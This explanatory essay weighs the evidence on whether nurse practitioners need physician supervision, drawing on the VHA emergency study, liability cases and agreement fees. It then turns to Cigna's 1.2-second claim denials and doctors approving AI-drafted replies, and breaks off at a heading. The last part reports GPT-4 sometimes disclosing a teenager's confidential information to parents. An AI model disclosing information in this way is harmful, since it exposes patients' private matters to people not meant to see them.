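In December 2016 the VHA gave its NPs full practice authority, even in states whose laws required supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) examined 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020. The American Economic Review published the study in 2026.

Departments gave NPs the healthier patients, so it is unfair to compare NPs with physicians using the raw data, in which NPs look better. NPs' patients stayed for 120 minutes on average, compared with 175 for physicians' patients. In the next 30 days, 0.75% of NPs' patients had a preventable hospitalization, compared with 1.39% of physicians' patients. (A preventable hospitalization is a hospital stay for a condition that timely care can often keep under control, such as diabetes.)

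To get around the problem, Chan and Chen used the number of NPs on duty. Departments set their schedules months ahead, so a patient who arrives on a Tuesday with two NPs on duty should be no sicker than one who arrives on a Tuesday with one. But the first patient is more likely to see an NP, for reasons unrelated to her health. Chan and Chen compared patients at the same department and at similar times, and found that age, medical history and vital signs didn't vary with the number of NPs on duty, which makes the comparison close to assigning patients at random.

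Each additional NP on duty raised a patient's chance of seeing an NP by 18.6 percentage points and the rate of preventable hospitalization by 0.047 percentage points. If the extra NP affects only the patients she treats, those patients account for the whole increase, so seeing an NP instead of a physician raised the rate by 0.047/0.186 = 0.25 percentage points, or 20% of the 1.23% average.

The table gives the main results, with confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

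| Outcome | Effect of seeing an NP instead of a physician | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | +11% (18 minutes) | +2% to +22% |
| Cost of the emergency visit | +7% ($66) | +1% to +14% |
| Preventable hospitalization within 30 days | +20% | +1% to +39% |
| Death within 30 days | −9% | −27% to +9% |

The NPs took longer and their care cost more. Their patients probably had more preventable hospitalizations, although the true increase could be very small. There is no sign of additional deaths. Chan and Chen estimate that giving NPs a quarter of the VHA's emergency patients would add $197 million a year in medical spending, or $129 million after savings on salaries. The $197 million estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million.

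The NPs seem to have been less sure of their diagnoses. They ordered more scans and asked for more specialist consultations. They prescribed antibiotics somewhat more often to patients with respiratory or urinary infections, yet more of these patients came back with an infection.

States that require NPs to work under supervision before practicing independently assume that experience closes the gap between NPs and physicians. Chan and Chen's results support this only in part. Among clinicians who had seen more cases of a patient's condition, the differences between NPs and physicians in length of stay and cost were about half as large, but the difference in preventable hospitalizations was no smaller.

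Chan and Chen's study is a poor basis for assuming that NPs can safely handle simple cases unsupervised. For patients with fewer chronic conditions, the differences in cost and length of stay were smaller, but the increase in preventable hospitalizations was larger. In the healthiest quarter of patients, seeing an NP raised the rate of these hospitalizations by an estimated 0.56 percentage points, although the group's average rate was only 0.25%. If a quarter of them saw an NP, the estimate would mean that NPs' patients had about six times the rate of physicians' patients, which is hard to believe. For the sickest quarter, the estimate was a statistically insignificant decrease. Chan and Chen suggest that NPs made up for lower skill by giving very sick patients much more care.

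Clinicians within each profession also differed far more than the two professions did on average. Chan and Chen estimate that a randomly chosen NP would outperform a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time. They define better performance as lower total spending per case, including the cost of later preventable hospitalizations, so this measure only partly reflects safety. Still, if every NP must have a physician supervisor, some NPs will be supervised by physicians who perform worse than they do.

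### Why this isn't a test of supervision

Chan and Chen compared unsupervised NPs with physicians, not with supervised NPs, so their study didn't measure the effect of supervision. Their results suggest that a supervisor would have something to correct, but they don't show whether she would succeed in correcting it.

Suppose 1.48% of unsupervised NPs' patients have a preventable hospitalization, compared with 1.23% of similar patients who see physicians. If supervision closed half of that gap, the NPs' rate would fall to about 1.36%, an 8% reduction. If physicians signed the charts without reading them, the rate would stay at 1.48%.

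Chan regards the question as open. In the AMA interview *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, Smith asked what researchers should study next. Chan wanted to know whether anything could narrow the gap, and listed training, decision support, and "whether collaboration or supervision helps".

VHA emergency departments must have at least one physician on duty at all times, and the NPs in the study were free to ask for advice. The AMA therefore goes too far when it presents the study as evidence about NPs who work alone. O'Reilly, in *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, describes their care as "without physician supervision or collaboration".

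The NPs may not have asked those physicians for much help, however. Chan and Chen looked at about 148,000 patients whom NPs treated on days with one NP and at least one physician on duty. If the NPs had relied heavily on the physicians, their patients should have done better when the physicians were better, but the researchers found no such relationship. They rated each physician by the death rate among that physician's own patients, which may not reflect how good the physician's advice is. The result suggests that having a good physician nearby doesn't do much by itself, but we can't infer from it what would happen if that physician examined each of the NP's cases.

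An earlier VHA study seems to offer the missing group of supervised NPs. *Doing More with Less* (Currie and Zhang, 2022) used data on 802,777 veterans whom the VHA had assigned to primary care clinicians almost at random. It found some evidence that NPs and PAs had better results than physicians, perhaps because the VHA chose especially good NPs and PAs to lead primary care teams. Nearly all of these patients enrolled before the 2016 change, and Chan and Chen note that the NPs and PAs largely had to work under physician supervision or oversight.

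The VHA's supervised NPs, who did well, worked in primary care. Its unsupervised NPs, who did worse, worked in emergency departments, where patients are sicker and decisions more urgent. Either the supervision or the setting could explain the difference in results. Currie and Zhang also didn't measure how much supervision took place.

### Five explanations for the small effect of repeal

If NPs sometimes make errors that a physician wouldn't, repeal might still have little visible effect for at least five reasons. More than one could apply, but they have different implications for whether supervision is worth having.

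| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it | Does real supervision help? |
|---|---|---|
| Review catches few errors | Errors don't increase when physicians who read charts carefully stop doing so | Not much |
| Supervision was nominal before repeal | Physicians rarely opened NPs' charts under the old law | Unknown |
| Supervision continues voluntarily after repeal | Physicians open as many charts as before | Unknown |
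| The measures are insensitive | Audits of charts find more errors, but malpractice payments and deaths don't change | Yes |
| Better access offsets lower quality | Existing patients do worse, while people who had trouble getting care do better | Yes |

There is little direct evidence that careful review catches few errors. The hospital trial by Finn and colleagues found no clear benefit from closer supervision of residents, but it couldn't rule out a large one. An observational study in three hospitals in Taiwan, *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, found that patients had higher odds of returning within 72 hours if the resident had worked for more than two hours without supervision. Gaps in supervision of 30 minutes to two hours were no worse than shorter ones. This suggests a supervisor does some good if she arrives in time.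 However, the longest gaps may have occurred on the busiest shifts, when care would have been worse anyway.

The evidence for nominal supervision is much stronger. It includes NPs' reports that their physicians never read their notes, as well as national data on emergency visits. Wu and Darracq (2021) found in *Comparing Physician Assistant and Nurse Practitioner Practice in U.S. Emergency Departments, 2010–2017* that PAs and NPs saw 21.0% of patients, and that 8.6% of patients saw a PA or NP and no physician. Physicians were therefore absent from about two-fifths of the visits that PAs and NPs handled, although no state let PAs practice independently in those years. Most of these absences were probably legal, because a supervising physician seldom has to see the patient, and some physicians may have read the chart later. Repealing a supervision requirement would not remove a physician from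 these visits, because none was present.

Some real supervision also continues after repeal. Many NPs in full practice states still have agreements with physicians, usually because their employers require them. NPs without an agreement can still seek help. In VHA emergency departments, seeing an NP instead of a physician raised a patient's chance of a formal consultation by 2.6 percentage points, or 11%. These consultations usually involved specialists from outside the department, and they help only when the NP knows to ask.

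Electronic record systems log who opened a note and when, so researchers could use these logs to find out how much supervision repeal removes. If physicians opened few of an NP's notes before repeal, supervision was already nominal. If they opened many both before and after, supervision continued despite repeal. In either case, the lack of any change in patients' health would not show whether reading the notes helps.

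### What the usual measures can miss

Malpractice payments and deaths miss most errors, and surveys of patients' general health may be no better. *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States* (Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) looked for states that had changed their laws abruptly, with no other major nurse practitioner legislation for several years before or after. It began with 29 jurisdictions that had made significant changes. Only Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota remained after it excluded states with other relevant reforms and those too small for the survey's privacy rules.

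The study measured health by whether people had significant trouble with everyday activities. This measure barely differed between states that dropped their supervision rules and states that kept them. But if a nurse practitioner misses an early cancer or prescribes the wrong antibiotic for a sore throat, the mistake will rarely affect whether the patient can get dressed that month.

With all the controls included, primary care visits to NPs rose by about 1%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.5% to +4.5%, so the study couldn't establish that people saw NPs more often. A study that can't detect whether NPs treated more patients is unlikely to detect a change in the errors they made. The paper nonetheless summarizes its findings as showing that full practice authority improves access and patient outcomes, a much stronger claim than these estimates support.

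Improved access could also hide a fall in quality. AONL's *Study*, a news item from an association of nurse leaders, describes research on Medicare patients that found NPs provided more services in states with full practice authority, while physicians provided no fewer. If so, at least some NP visits added to physician care rather than replacing it.

In the VHA, preventable hospitalizations rose when patients saw an NP instead of a physician. Yet the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors full practice authority, cites a 2025 study in the Journal of Health Economics suggesting that repeal helps some patients avoid them. After repeal, the average preventable hospitalization lasted longer, as one would expect if the healthier patients no longer needed to be admitted.

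Both findings could be right. Everyone in the VHA study had already reached an emergency department and would see a clinician. In a town with too few doctors, patients who can't see an NP may wait two months for an appointment or not go at all. Care from an NP could be slightly worse than care from a physician and still be much better than no care. In the AMA interview, Chan similarly distinguishes the effect of a state letting NPs practice independently from the effect of a patient seeing an NP instead of a physician.

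If better access is offsetting lower-quality care, a state might do better to improve access and keep some real review, provided physicians could do the review without seeing fewer patients themselves. A state that requires NPs to find a physician before opening a clinic may lose the additional care and get a physician's signature without any real review.

### How a 10% benefit becomes a 2% effect

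Studies of state laws could easily miss a worthwhile effect of supervision, even if the benefits of access didn't mask it. Suppose real review prevents 10% of harm, but only 20% of a state's NPs receive it, and repeal ends it for all those NPs. Nothing changes for the other 80%, whose supervision is nominal or stays the same after repeal.

Let 100 be the amount of harm if nobody receives this review. Before repeal, the total is 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 90 = 98. Afterward it is 100. Repeal therefore increases harm by about 2%, although it increases harm by 11% among the patients of NPs who lost the review (from 90 to 100). As an approximation,

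**effect of repeal on harm = share of practitioners who lose real review × share of harm that review prevents**

The effect shrinks again if the study measures harm among everyone in the state. If NPs account for a quarter of that harm, a 2% increase in their part of it would raise the total by only 0.5%.

Studies of state laws can't realistically detect effects this small. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is about 2.8 times its standard error. Markowitz and Smith's standard error for NP malpractice payments was 0.184 on a logarithmic scale, so the smallest increase they had an 80% chance of detecting was about 67% (e^(2.8 × 0.184) = 1.67). To have the same chance of detecting a 2% increase, they would have needed a standard error of about 0.007, which would take nearly 700 times as much data. Researchers can't get that much data from state repeals,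 because there are only 50 states and they can't repeal the same law many times.

More precise data on individual patients would help, but not enough to detect a small difference. Chan and Chen had data on over a million visits, but their standard error for preventable hospitalizations was still about 10% of the average rate, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 27% or more. They would almost certainly have missed a 2% difference between NPs and physicians.

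Even a perfect estimate of 2% would not show how well review works. The same 2% would result if review prevented 40% of harm and only 5% of NPs lost review, or if it prevented 2% of harm and every NP lost it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how much real review the law produced, and hardly any studies of repeal have measured that.

A legislator deciding whether to keep a requirement as it is should weigh the 2% against the cost of the requirement and any care patients lose because of it. For a hospital deciding whether to pay physicians to read NPs' charts, the relevant figure is the 10% or the 40%, because the hospital can make sure the reading takes place. A study that finds no effect of repeal may be a good reason for the legislator to drop the requirement, but it gives the hospital very little reason to stop the reviews.

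### A more direct test

A large health system could randomly assign some NPs' patients to real-time physician review and have NPs treat the others on their own, with help available on request. It would have to record whether the physician examined each case, because otherwise the trial might compare two groups that received almost the same care.

The trial's outcome would also have to be chosen carefully, because detecting a small change in a rare event takes many visits. Suppose the VHA ran the trial in emergency departments and hoped to reduce preventable hospitalizations among NPs' patients by 10%, from 0.75% to 0.675%. It would need about 200,000 visits in each group, or 400,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. NPs in the 44 departments Chan and Chen studied handled only about 265,000 visits in three years.

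Errors are much more common than hospitalizations, so a trial that used independent reviewers to find errors could be far smaller. The French trial of cross-checking between emergency physicians detected a 40% reduction in adverse events, including near misses, with 1,680 patients. Detecting a 10% reduction would take more patients, but probably not hundreds of thousands. Reviewers would need to check test results and later visits as well as the NP's notes.

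## What else does a supervision requirement do?

A supervision requirement has effects even if the physician never opens a chart. It gives an injured patient another person to sue and the NP or PA a physician to call. It also lets physicians decide which NPs and PAs may practice, and charge for agreeing to supervise them.

### Who answers for a mistake

An injured patient can hold a physician responsible for an NP's or PA's mistake on two grounds. Under vicarious liability, one person answers for another's negligence because of their relationship, usually employment, so the physician can be liable without having done anything wrong. Negligent supervision is the physician's own failure, such as not training a new PA. *Careful Collaboration* (Freeden, 2025), a malpractice insurer's guide, notes that one lawsuit can allege both.

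States differ in how far they hold physicians liable for the work of PAs and NPs. In *Cox v. M. A. Primary and Urgent Care Clinic* (2010), the Supreme Court of Tennessee held that a PA generally acts as the supervising physician's agent, so the physician can be vicariously liable. Illinois's *Collaborating physician liability* provision protects physicians who only signed an NP's agreement or orders, with exceptions such as when the physician had reason to believe the NP wasn't competent. New Hampshire's *Physician Liability* provision similarly protects physicians who collaborate with PAs.

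The patient in the Tennessee case still lost. Her expert was a cardiologist who had never worked with PAs, and the court held that a PA has to meet the standard of a competent PA, not of a physician. She was therefore not entitled to the care a physician would have given, even though a physician was legally responsible for her treatment.

The physician in *Collip v. Ratts* (2015), an Indiana Court of Appeals case, had done almost none of the supervision he had agreed to. John Collip's agreement with NP Dena Barger required him to review at least 5% of her charts every week. According to counsel at the oral argument, he never reviewed one. He had similar agreements with 11 or 12 other NPs and worked 90 hours a week in his own practice. He did look at a few of Barger's notes, worried about how many narcotics she was prescribing, and suggested a seminar, but didn't follow up. In March 2009 one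 of her patients, Robert Ratts, died partly from a mixture of drugs. Ratts had a history of suicide attempts and drug abuse, and Barger had prescribed him methadone, another opioid and Xanax.

Collip argued that he owed Ratts no duty because he had never seen Ratts or his records. The court replied that accepting this argument would encourage physicians to put their "blinders on". It held that a physician owes the NP's patients a duty of reasonable care in carrying out the agreement, and left the trial court to decide whether Collip had breached that duty and caused the death.

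The court added that a physician who reviews the required share of charts and sees nothing troubling has not breached this duty, even if the NP then harms someone. If Ratts visited six times that winter and Collip had read a random 5% of charts, Collip would have had a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of seeing at least one of Ratts's. He would have had a 74% chance of doing all that the agreement required without coming across the case.

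An agreement that promises less review also gives the physician fewer obligations to breach. *Harper v. Hippensteel (Summary)*, a note from the health law firm Horty Springer, reports that two years earlier the same court found that a physician who had agreed to be available to an NP owed no duty to a patient who died, because the physician and the patient had no physician-patient relationship.

### Does signing the chart add to the risk?

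Signing seems to matter less for liability than being the supervisor. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a New York case in which a PA in an emergency department diagnosed a man's leg pain as a muscle strain. The next day an orthopedist found compartment syndrome, a build-up of pressure that damages muscles and nerves. The emergency physician had signed the PA's note without ever seeing the patient. In *Shajan v South Nassau Communities Hosp* (2012), New York's Appellate Division refused to dismiss the claim against her because she hadn't shown that she wasn't responsible for supervising the PA, and the court didn't mention the signature.

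Rymarski and Lavoie, writing for a Massachusetts law firm, conclude that co-signing does not change a physician's liability in that state, because physicians who employ a PA are already liable for what the PA does. Leaving a chart unsigned might make the supervisor harder to identify, but this offers little protection. If they are right, ending co-signature requirements should shift little blame from physicians to PAs.

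A supervising physician can face worse consequences for not reading a chart than for not signing it. The Hospitalist describes a 2006 Florida case in which a court dismissed the nurse practitioner who had made the wrong diagnosis, leaving the physician as the only defendant. The nurse practitioner had given him the information he needed, but he hadn't looked at the chart, even though their agreement required him to.

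Physicians can be sued over patients they have never met. ACEP's *Malpractice Suits Involving NPs and PAs Can Spell Trouble for Supervising Docs* reports on a study by Ghaith and Lindor of 144 verdicts and settlements from 1985 to 2020. Patients sued the supervising physician in at least 96 of them. In 71 of those, the physician had no part in the visit. The physician had heard about the patient during the visit in 17 and had seen the patient in five, and the records were unclear in the rest. About 26% of the cases ended with the physician found negligent, with a mean award of $3.2 million, and another 28% ended in a settlement. Large disputes are more likely to appear in a legal database, so the typical claim is probably smaller.

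### Does liability make supervisors careful?

A physician who might have to pay for an NP's mistakes has a reason to turn down weak NPs and monitor the others. Physicians' malpractice payments fall after states repeal supervision requirements, so the risk is real, but it is small for any one agreement. MDedge's *Malpractice risks for docs who oversee NPs or PAs* reports that the average payment in a lawsuit against an NP was $332,187 in 2022. If NPs' mistakes led to two payments a year per 1,000 NPs, roughly the rate for PAs, the expected cost would be about $660 a year per NP (0.002 × $332,187).

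Some payments for NPs' mistakes are recorded under physicians' names, so the true cost is higher. Even if it were five times as high, it would be about $3,300 a year, and an insurer would normally pay most of that. In Martin and Alexander's survey, nurses who personally paid a physician typically paid $6,000 a year. A physician can therefore make a substantial profit by signing the agreement and reading nothing.

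Martin and Alexander found no significant difference in fees between early-career and established nurses, although physicians who set their fees according to risk should charge novices more. Physicians might instead turn novices away or watch them more closely. The survey didn't measure how often physicians turned novices away, and Rudner and Kung found that some new nurse practitioners in Florida had no oversight.

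Some liability rules discourage physicians from reviewing NPs' work. In Illinois, physicians can lose the statute's protection if they have reason to believe that an NP isn't competent, and reading the NP's charts is one of the most likely ways to find such a reason. Indiana's rule is better in this respect because it penalizes physicians for skipping the review, but it also gives them a reason to promise as little review as the state allows. Rymarski and Lavoie similarly warn employers that a very detailed supervision policy can create liability if staff don't follow it exactly.

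Physicians may worry more about lawsuits than the average cost suggests. The cases Ghaith and Lindor studied took a median of five years to resolve, and state boards can also discipline physicians for poor supervision. But worrying about these risks doesn't give physicians more time to supervise. William Sullivan, an emergency physician and attorney, told MDedge that employed physicians usually get no extra pay for supervising and may get no extra time. In an article by Kusterbeck, Lindor argues that physicians need time set aside to supervise, not just to sign charts when they finish work.

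Liability more clearly helps patients get compensation. McMichael notes that supervision laws can make it easier for patients to establish that a physician is liable. *Case Study*, from MLMIC, another malpractice insurer, describes a New York case in which the physician and the NP each contributed half of a $1.3 million settlement. The patient might have received less if the NP had been the only person they could sue.

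A state could achieve much the same by requiring NPs to carry enough insurance. Even without a supervision requirement, most patients could still sue an employer, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence and only about 3% of full-time NPs are self-employed.

### Having someone to call

Consulting a physician while the patient is still there can help in a way that later chart review can't. Freeden describes a 23-year-old woman who came to an emergency room with a fever and abdominal pain. The PA sent her home with a diagnosis of possible gastroenteritis and bronchitis, without consulting the physician on site. Three days later she came back with a perforated appendix. The physician co-signed the PA's notes a few days after the first visit. Experts who reviewed the case believed a consultation would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

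Most NPs do consult physicians, but it isn't clear how often. In Martin and Alexander's survey, 94% of nurses had discussed a case with their physician team in the past month, and 79% had referred a patient to a member of that team. But an NP who sees 20 patients a day, or about 400 a month, could be counted in the 94% after asking about only one of them. Only 61.5% were in touch with their supervising physician by phone, text or email at least once a month, so some of the advice probably came from other physicians. In the Dutch hospital study, about a third of NPs' and PAs' tasks involved supervision or consultation, but the American figures can't establish a rate nearly that high.

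Nearly two-thirds of Ghaith and Lindor's cases concerned a failure to diagnose, and the physician seldom heard about the patient in time. This might mean that consultation prevents such errors, or that NPs and PAs rarely consult anyone, whether or not the visit goes well. The study had no comparison group of visits that didn't lead to a lawsuit, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

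Requiring a physician to be available doesn't ensure that anyone consults them. The PA who missed the appendicitis had a physician in the same department. The NPs in the VHA study did too, but they may not have asked for much help. The French emergency physicians who reduced errors met to discuss cases three times a day, whether or not anyone had a question. If a state wants the benefit of consultation, it may do better to require conversations about certain kinds of patient than to require only that a physician be named and reachable by phone.

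NPs in hospitals and group practices would have colleagues to ask even without a law. A requirement adds the most for an NP working alone in a rural clinic, but that NP is also likely to have the hardest time getting a physician to sign.

### What an agreement costs

In Martin and Alexander's 2017 survey, one in five nurses with agreements said that they or their facility paid a physician for the agreement. Nurses in nurse-run clinics reported this much more often.

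| Nurses with an agreement | Share reporting a fee |
|---|---|
| In a private practice run by an advanced practice nurse | 53.9% |
| In a large health facility or system | 17.6% |
| In a private practice run by a physician | 10.1% |
| Physician in the same office or clinic | 12.6% |
| Physician elsewhere in the same town | 31.3% |
| Rural | 27.3% |
| Urban | 16.9% |

Nurses who paid the fee themselves typically paid $650 to set up the agreement and $500 a month to maintain it. The highest monthly fee was $4,167, or $50,000 a year. Martin and Alexander stress that fees often exceed $6,000 a year, but only 96 nurses, about 1.5% of those with an agreement, reported paying that much themselves to maintain it. The survey doesn't include what facilities paid. The fee isn't a personal burden for most NPs, but it can be a serious one for an NP who wants to open a clinic.

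How supervising physicians are paid also affects their incentive to supervise closely. *Advanced Practice Provider Supervision* (2025), a review in a healthcare management journal, lists flat fees and hourly rates as common arrangements. A physician on a flat fee earns the same whether she reads every chart or none. When the NP pays, as Barger did, a strict supervisor risks losing the income to a more lenient one.

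An NP can also lose the right to practice if her supervising physician retires, moves or dies. About a third of the nurses in the survey had lost a supervisor or needed to change one, and some took more than six months to find a replacement.

The New Hampshire General Court's *Final Report of the Committee to Research Physician Assistant Scope of Practice* (2024) found similar problems among PAs. Those who owned a practice or lost their collaborating physician had to pay a physician over $12,000 a year to sign an agreement, or close and leave hundreds of patients without primary care. Major employers had also stopped hiring PAs, or let them go, because of the paperwork. The committee relied heavily on testimony from people with a stake in the rules, and its clerk was a PA who said she had been unable to find work for 18 months. The state's medical society opposed letting PAs practice without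 agreements, citing patient safety.

### Supply, pay and access

If agreements keep NPs out of places that need them, repeal should bring more NPs to those places. McMichael (2018) found in *Beyond Physicians* that relaxing the rules increased the supply of NPs by 60% in areas with few physicians, and by less where physicians were more common. Dillender and colleagues found no increase in total NP employment across the states that changed their laws between 2011 and 2019. Both findings could be right if NPs moved to areas with few physicians. Dillender and colleagues' estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in employment.

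Employers posted about 31% more jobs for NPs from two years after the change (95% confidence interval about 4% to 66%), with similar increases in areas with and without a shortage of health workers. NPs' earnings rose by about 5%. The share of NPs who were self-employed rose by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of about 3%, as one would expect if agreements had been keeping some NPs from opening clinics.

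Dillender and colleagues infer too much from the job postings when they conclude that employers don't believe NPs need physician oversight to provide good care. Employers would also want more NPs simply because each one had become cheaper to use, and an employer doesn't bear all the consequences of a missed diagnosis. Many employers also keep requiring agreements after the law no longer does.

*Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants* (McMichael, 2025) found little evidence that NPs and PAs began providing specialty services after states relaxed their rules, although NPs in rural areas may have specialized somewhat more. This bears on the worry that independent NPs and PAs will take on work they aren't trained for.

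### The case for keeping a requirement

A supervision requirement could protect patients by keeping the worst practitioners out, if physicians refuse to sign for them. Barger could not prescribe without Collip, and he knew that he held the "keys to the drugstore". He had doubts about her prescribing but did not use that power. Other physicians may use it, and their refusals would not appear in malpractice data. But an NP whom one physician turns down can look for another, and she is a source of income for a physician who is willing to sign a dozen agreements.

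The argument for mentoring is stronger. New NPs have much to learn, and so do experienced ones who change specialty. A short-staffed employer may not give them a mentor unless the law requires it. But the usual agreement is a poor way to provide one, because it imposes the same duties on an NP with 20 years' experience as on a new graduate, and often doesn't ensure that either gets much attention.

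A requirement also creates records that a regulator or a court can use. Indiana's rules required NPs' agreements to provide for review of at least 5% of charts, chosen at random, and to list every other agreement the physician had. Anyone who read Collip's agreements could have seen that he had taken on about a dozen NPs. If each saw 100 patients a week, he would have had to review 60 charts a week, which at three minutes each would have added three hours to his 90-hour week. Because the agreements specified a number, it was easy to establish that he hadn't done the review. A promise to "collaborate" would have been much harder to check. But the records didn't protect Ratts, because they came to light only after he died and his mother sued.

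### Supervision that ends with experience

Many states now require supervision only at the start of an NP's career. MDedge counted 27 states that had stopped requiring it for most NPs by 2023. Sixteen of them still required it for new NPs, for between six months and four years. New Hampshire adopted a similar rule for PAs in 2024. A PA with fewer than 8,000 hours of practice needs a written agreement only when working somewhere with no physician on staff. More experienced PAs in such places need a waiver from the medical board until the end of 2026, and neither a waiver nor an agreement after that.

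This answers several of the objections. It concentrates physicians' time on the people most likely to need it and frees experienced NPs from the fees and the risk of losing a supervisor. In New York, according to MLMIC, a physician's vicarious liability for an NP may depend on whether the NP has passed the state's 3,600-hour threshold, so the physician's legal risk can end along with the duty to review the NP's records.

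The thresholds look arbitrary. Virginia requires about seven times as many hours as Colorado, but its NPs probably don't take seven times as long to become safe. An NP may also learn little from supervised hours if nobody reads her notes. In the VHA study, experience closed only part of the gap between NPs and physicians. A single career-long count also doesn't account for changes of specialty. Pennsylvania's rules for PAs do, by requiring full countersignature again for 12 months after a change.

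A temporary supervision requirement can also make it harder for new NPs to get a first job. Dillender and colleagues suggest that some employers may hesitate to hire new NPs they expect to leave once they can practice independently. A new NP who can't find an employer has to find and pay a physician herself, early in her career, when she most needs one who will read her charts.

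## What happens when professionals must approve AI output faster than they can read it?

A nurse practitioner who sees 20 patients a day already writes more charts than most supervising physicians will read. A computer can send one professional thousands of decisions a day to approve. The clearest example of what can happen then predates today's AI and involved a fairly simple list of rules.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

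In many US states, a health insurer can't refuse a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors, called a medical director, has reviewed it. Regulators expect medical directors to examine the patient's records and use their own judgment. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, were rejecting claims without opening the patient's file.

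Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company listed the tests and treatments it would pay for with each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and medical directors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At three minutes a claim, the work would have taken 15,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 40 doctors full time over the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 of the claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

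The system made financial sense because a proper review was expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, since a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it. Cigna had found it easier to just pay for cheap tests. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than the few hundred dollars a proper review could cost.

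The review requirement could therefore have protected these patients even if the doctors never found a mistake, because real review would have made it pointless for Cigna to deny small claims. Doctors still signed every denial, but signing in batches removed that protection.

The speed of the reviews doesn't show that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, said it blocked payment for unnecessary or harmful care, and a good list could identify such care without a doctor reading each file. But some denials were clearly mistaken. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

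Most patients wouldn't have gone that far. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so few mistakes would come to light. In a follow-up article on a congressional inquiry, ProPublica reported that about 80% of appeals succeeded when Cigna refused to authorize care under its Medicare Advantage plans. Those are a different kind of denial, so the figure can't be applied to PxDx, and people with a strong case are more likely to appeal.

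Cigna called the original report "biased and incomplete". It said that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the system reviewed claims after patients received care and so never stopped anyone from getting it, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes a later court filing that called the article "misleading and inflammatory". In the filing, Cigna said the lawsuits that followed rested on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works.

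### Is pressing the button a decision?

One of those lawsuits, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, has produced a ruling on whether a medical director's sign-off counts as a decision. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd held that the plan's wording doesn't allow an algorithm to make the decision while a doctor merely "pushes the button".

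The judge reached a similar conclusion about a California law that lets only a competent licensed physician or other health professional deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. If doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, they could not even be said to oversee the algorithm.

This was an early ruling, in which the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true. He dismissed the complaints about PxDx from three of the six patients, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. He also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits, because none had identified the part of their plan that entitled them to the money, though he allowed them to try again.

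The facts are still in dispute. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial had been set for November 30, 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). Patients in Connecticut have brought a similar class action.

The ruling depended on wording that most physician supervision rules lack. The plans and the California law specify who must make the decision, so a court can ask whether that person made it. A court has much less basis for asking that when a rule requires only a collaborating physician or a signature.

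### Doctors who send AI drafts to patients

Cigna's doctors didn't have the patient's file in front of them and had little reason to slow down. Doctors who use AI to answer messages from their own patients are in a better position because they can read the whole draft and look up the record, and they may know the patient.

Professionals still miss errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary care doctors answer patients' messages using AI drafts, some of which were wrong. The doctors sent many of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that most missed critical mistakes, although they welcomed the tool as a way to save time.

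This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. But doctors also miss things when no machine is involved, so measuring the bias would require a comparison group of doctors who answered the same messages without a draft, or with a draft they believed a colleague had written.

A well-written draft may be harder to check than a clumsy one, because its style gives no sign of a problem. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals evaluated 20 replies to patients, half written by doctors and half by GPT-3.5. The professionals rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and easier to read, with no significant difference in accuracy. They correctly identified the source of about 62% of the replies (73% of the AI's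 and 50% of the doctors'), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A doctor could find some of the mistakes in drafts only by looking outside the draft. The same review describes a study by Tse and colleagues of messages sent through the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When someone else, such as a parent, was writing, GPT-4 detected this 76% of the time. In fewer than 1% of cases it disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. A reply about a teenager's medication may be accurate and still do harm if it goes to a parent who wasn't supposed to know, and a doctor who reads it only for medical accuracy will approve it.

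GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. That helps patients directly, but doctors, like nurses who double-check drugs, may stop looking closely when almost every draft is correct.

### Careful review uses up most of the time saved

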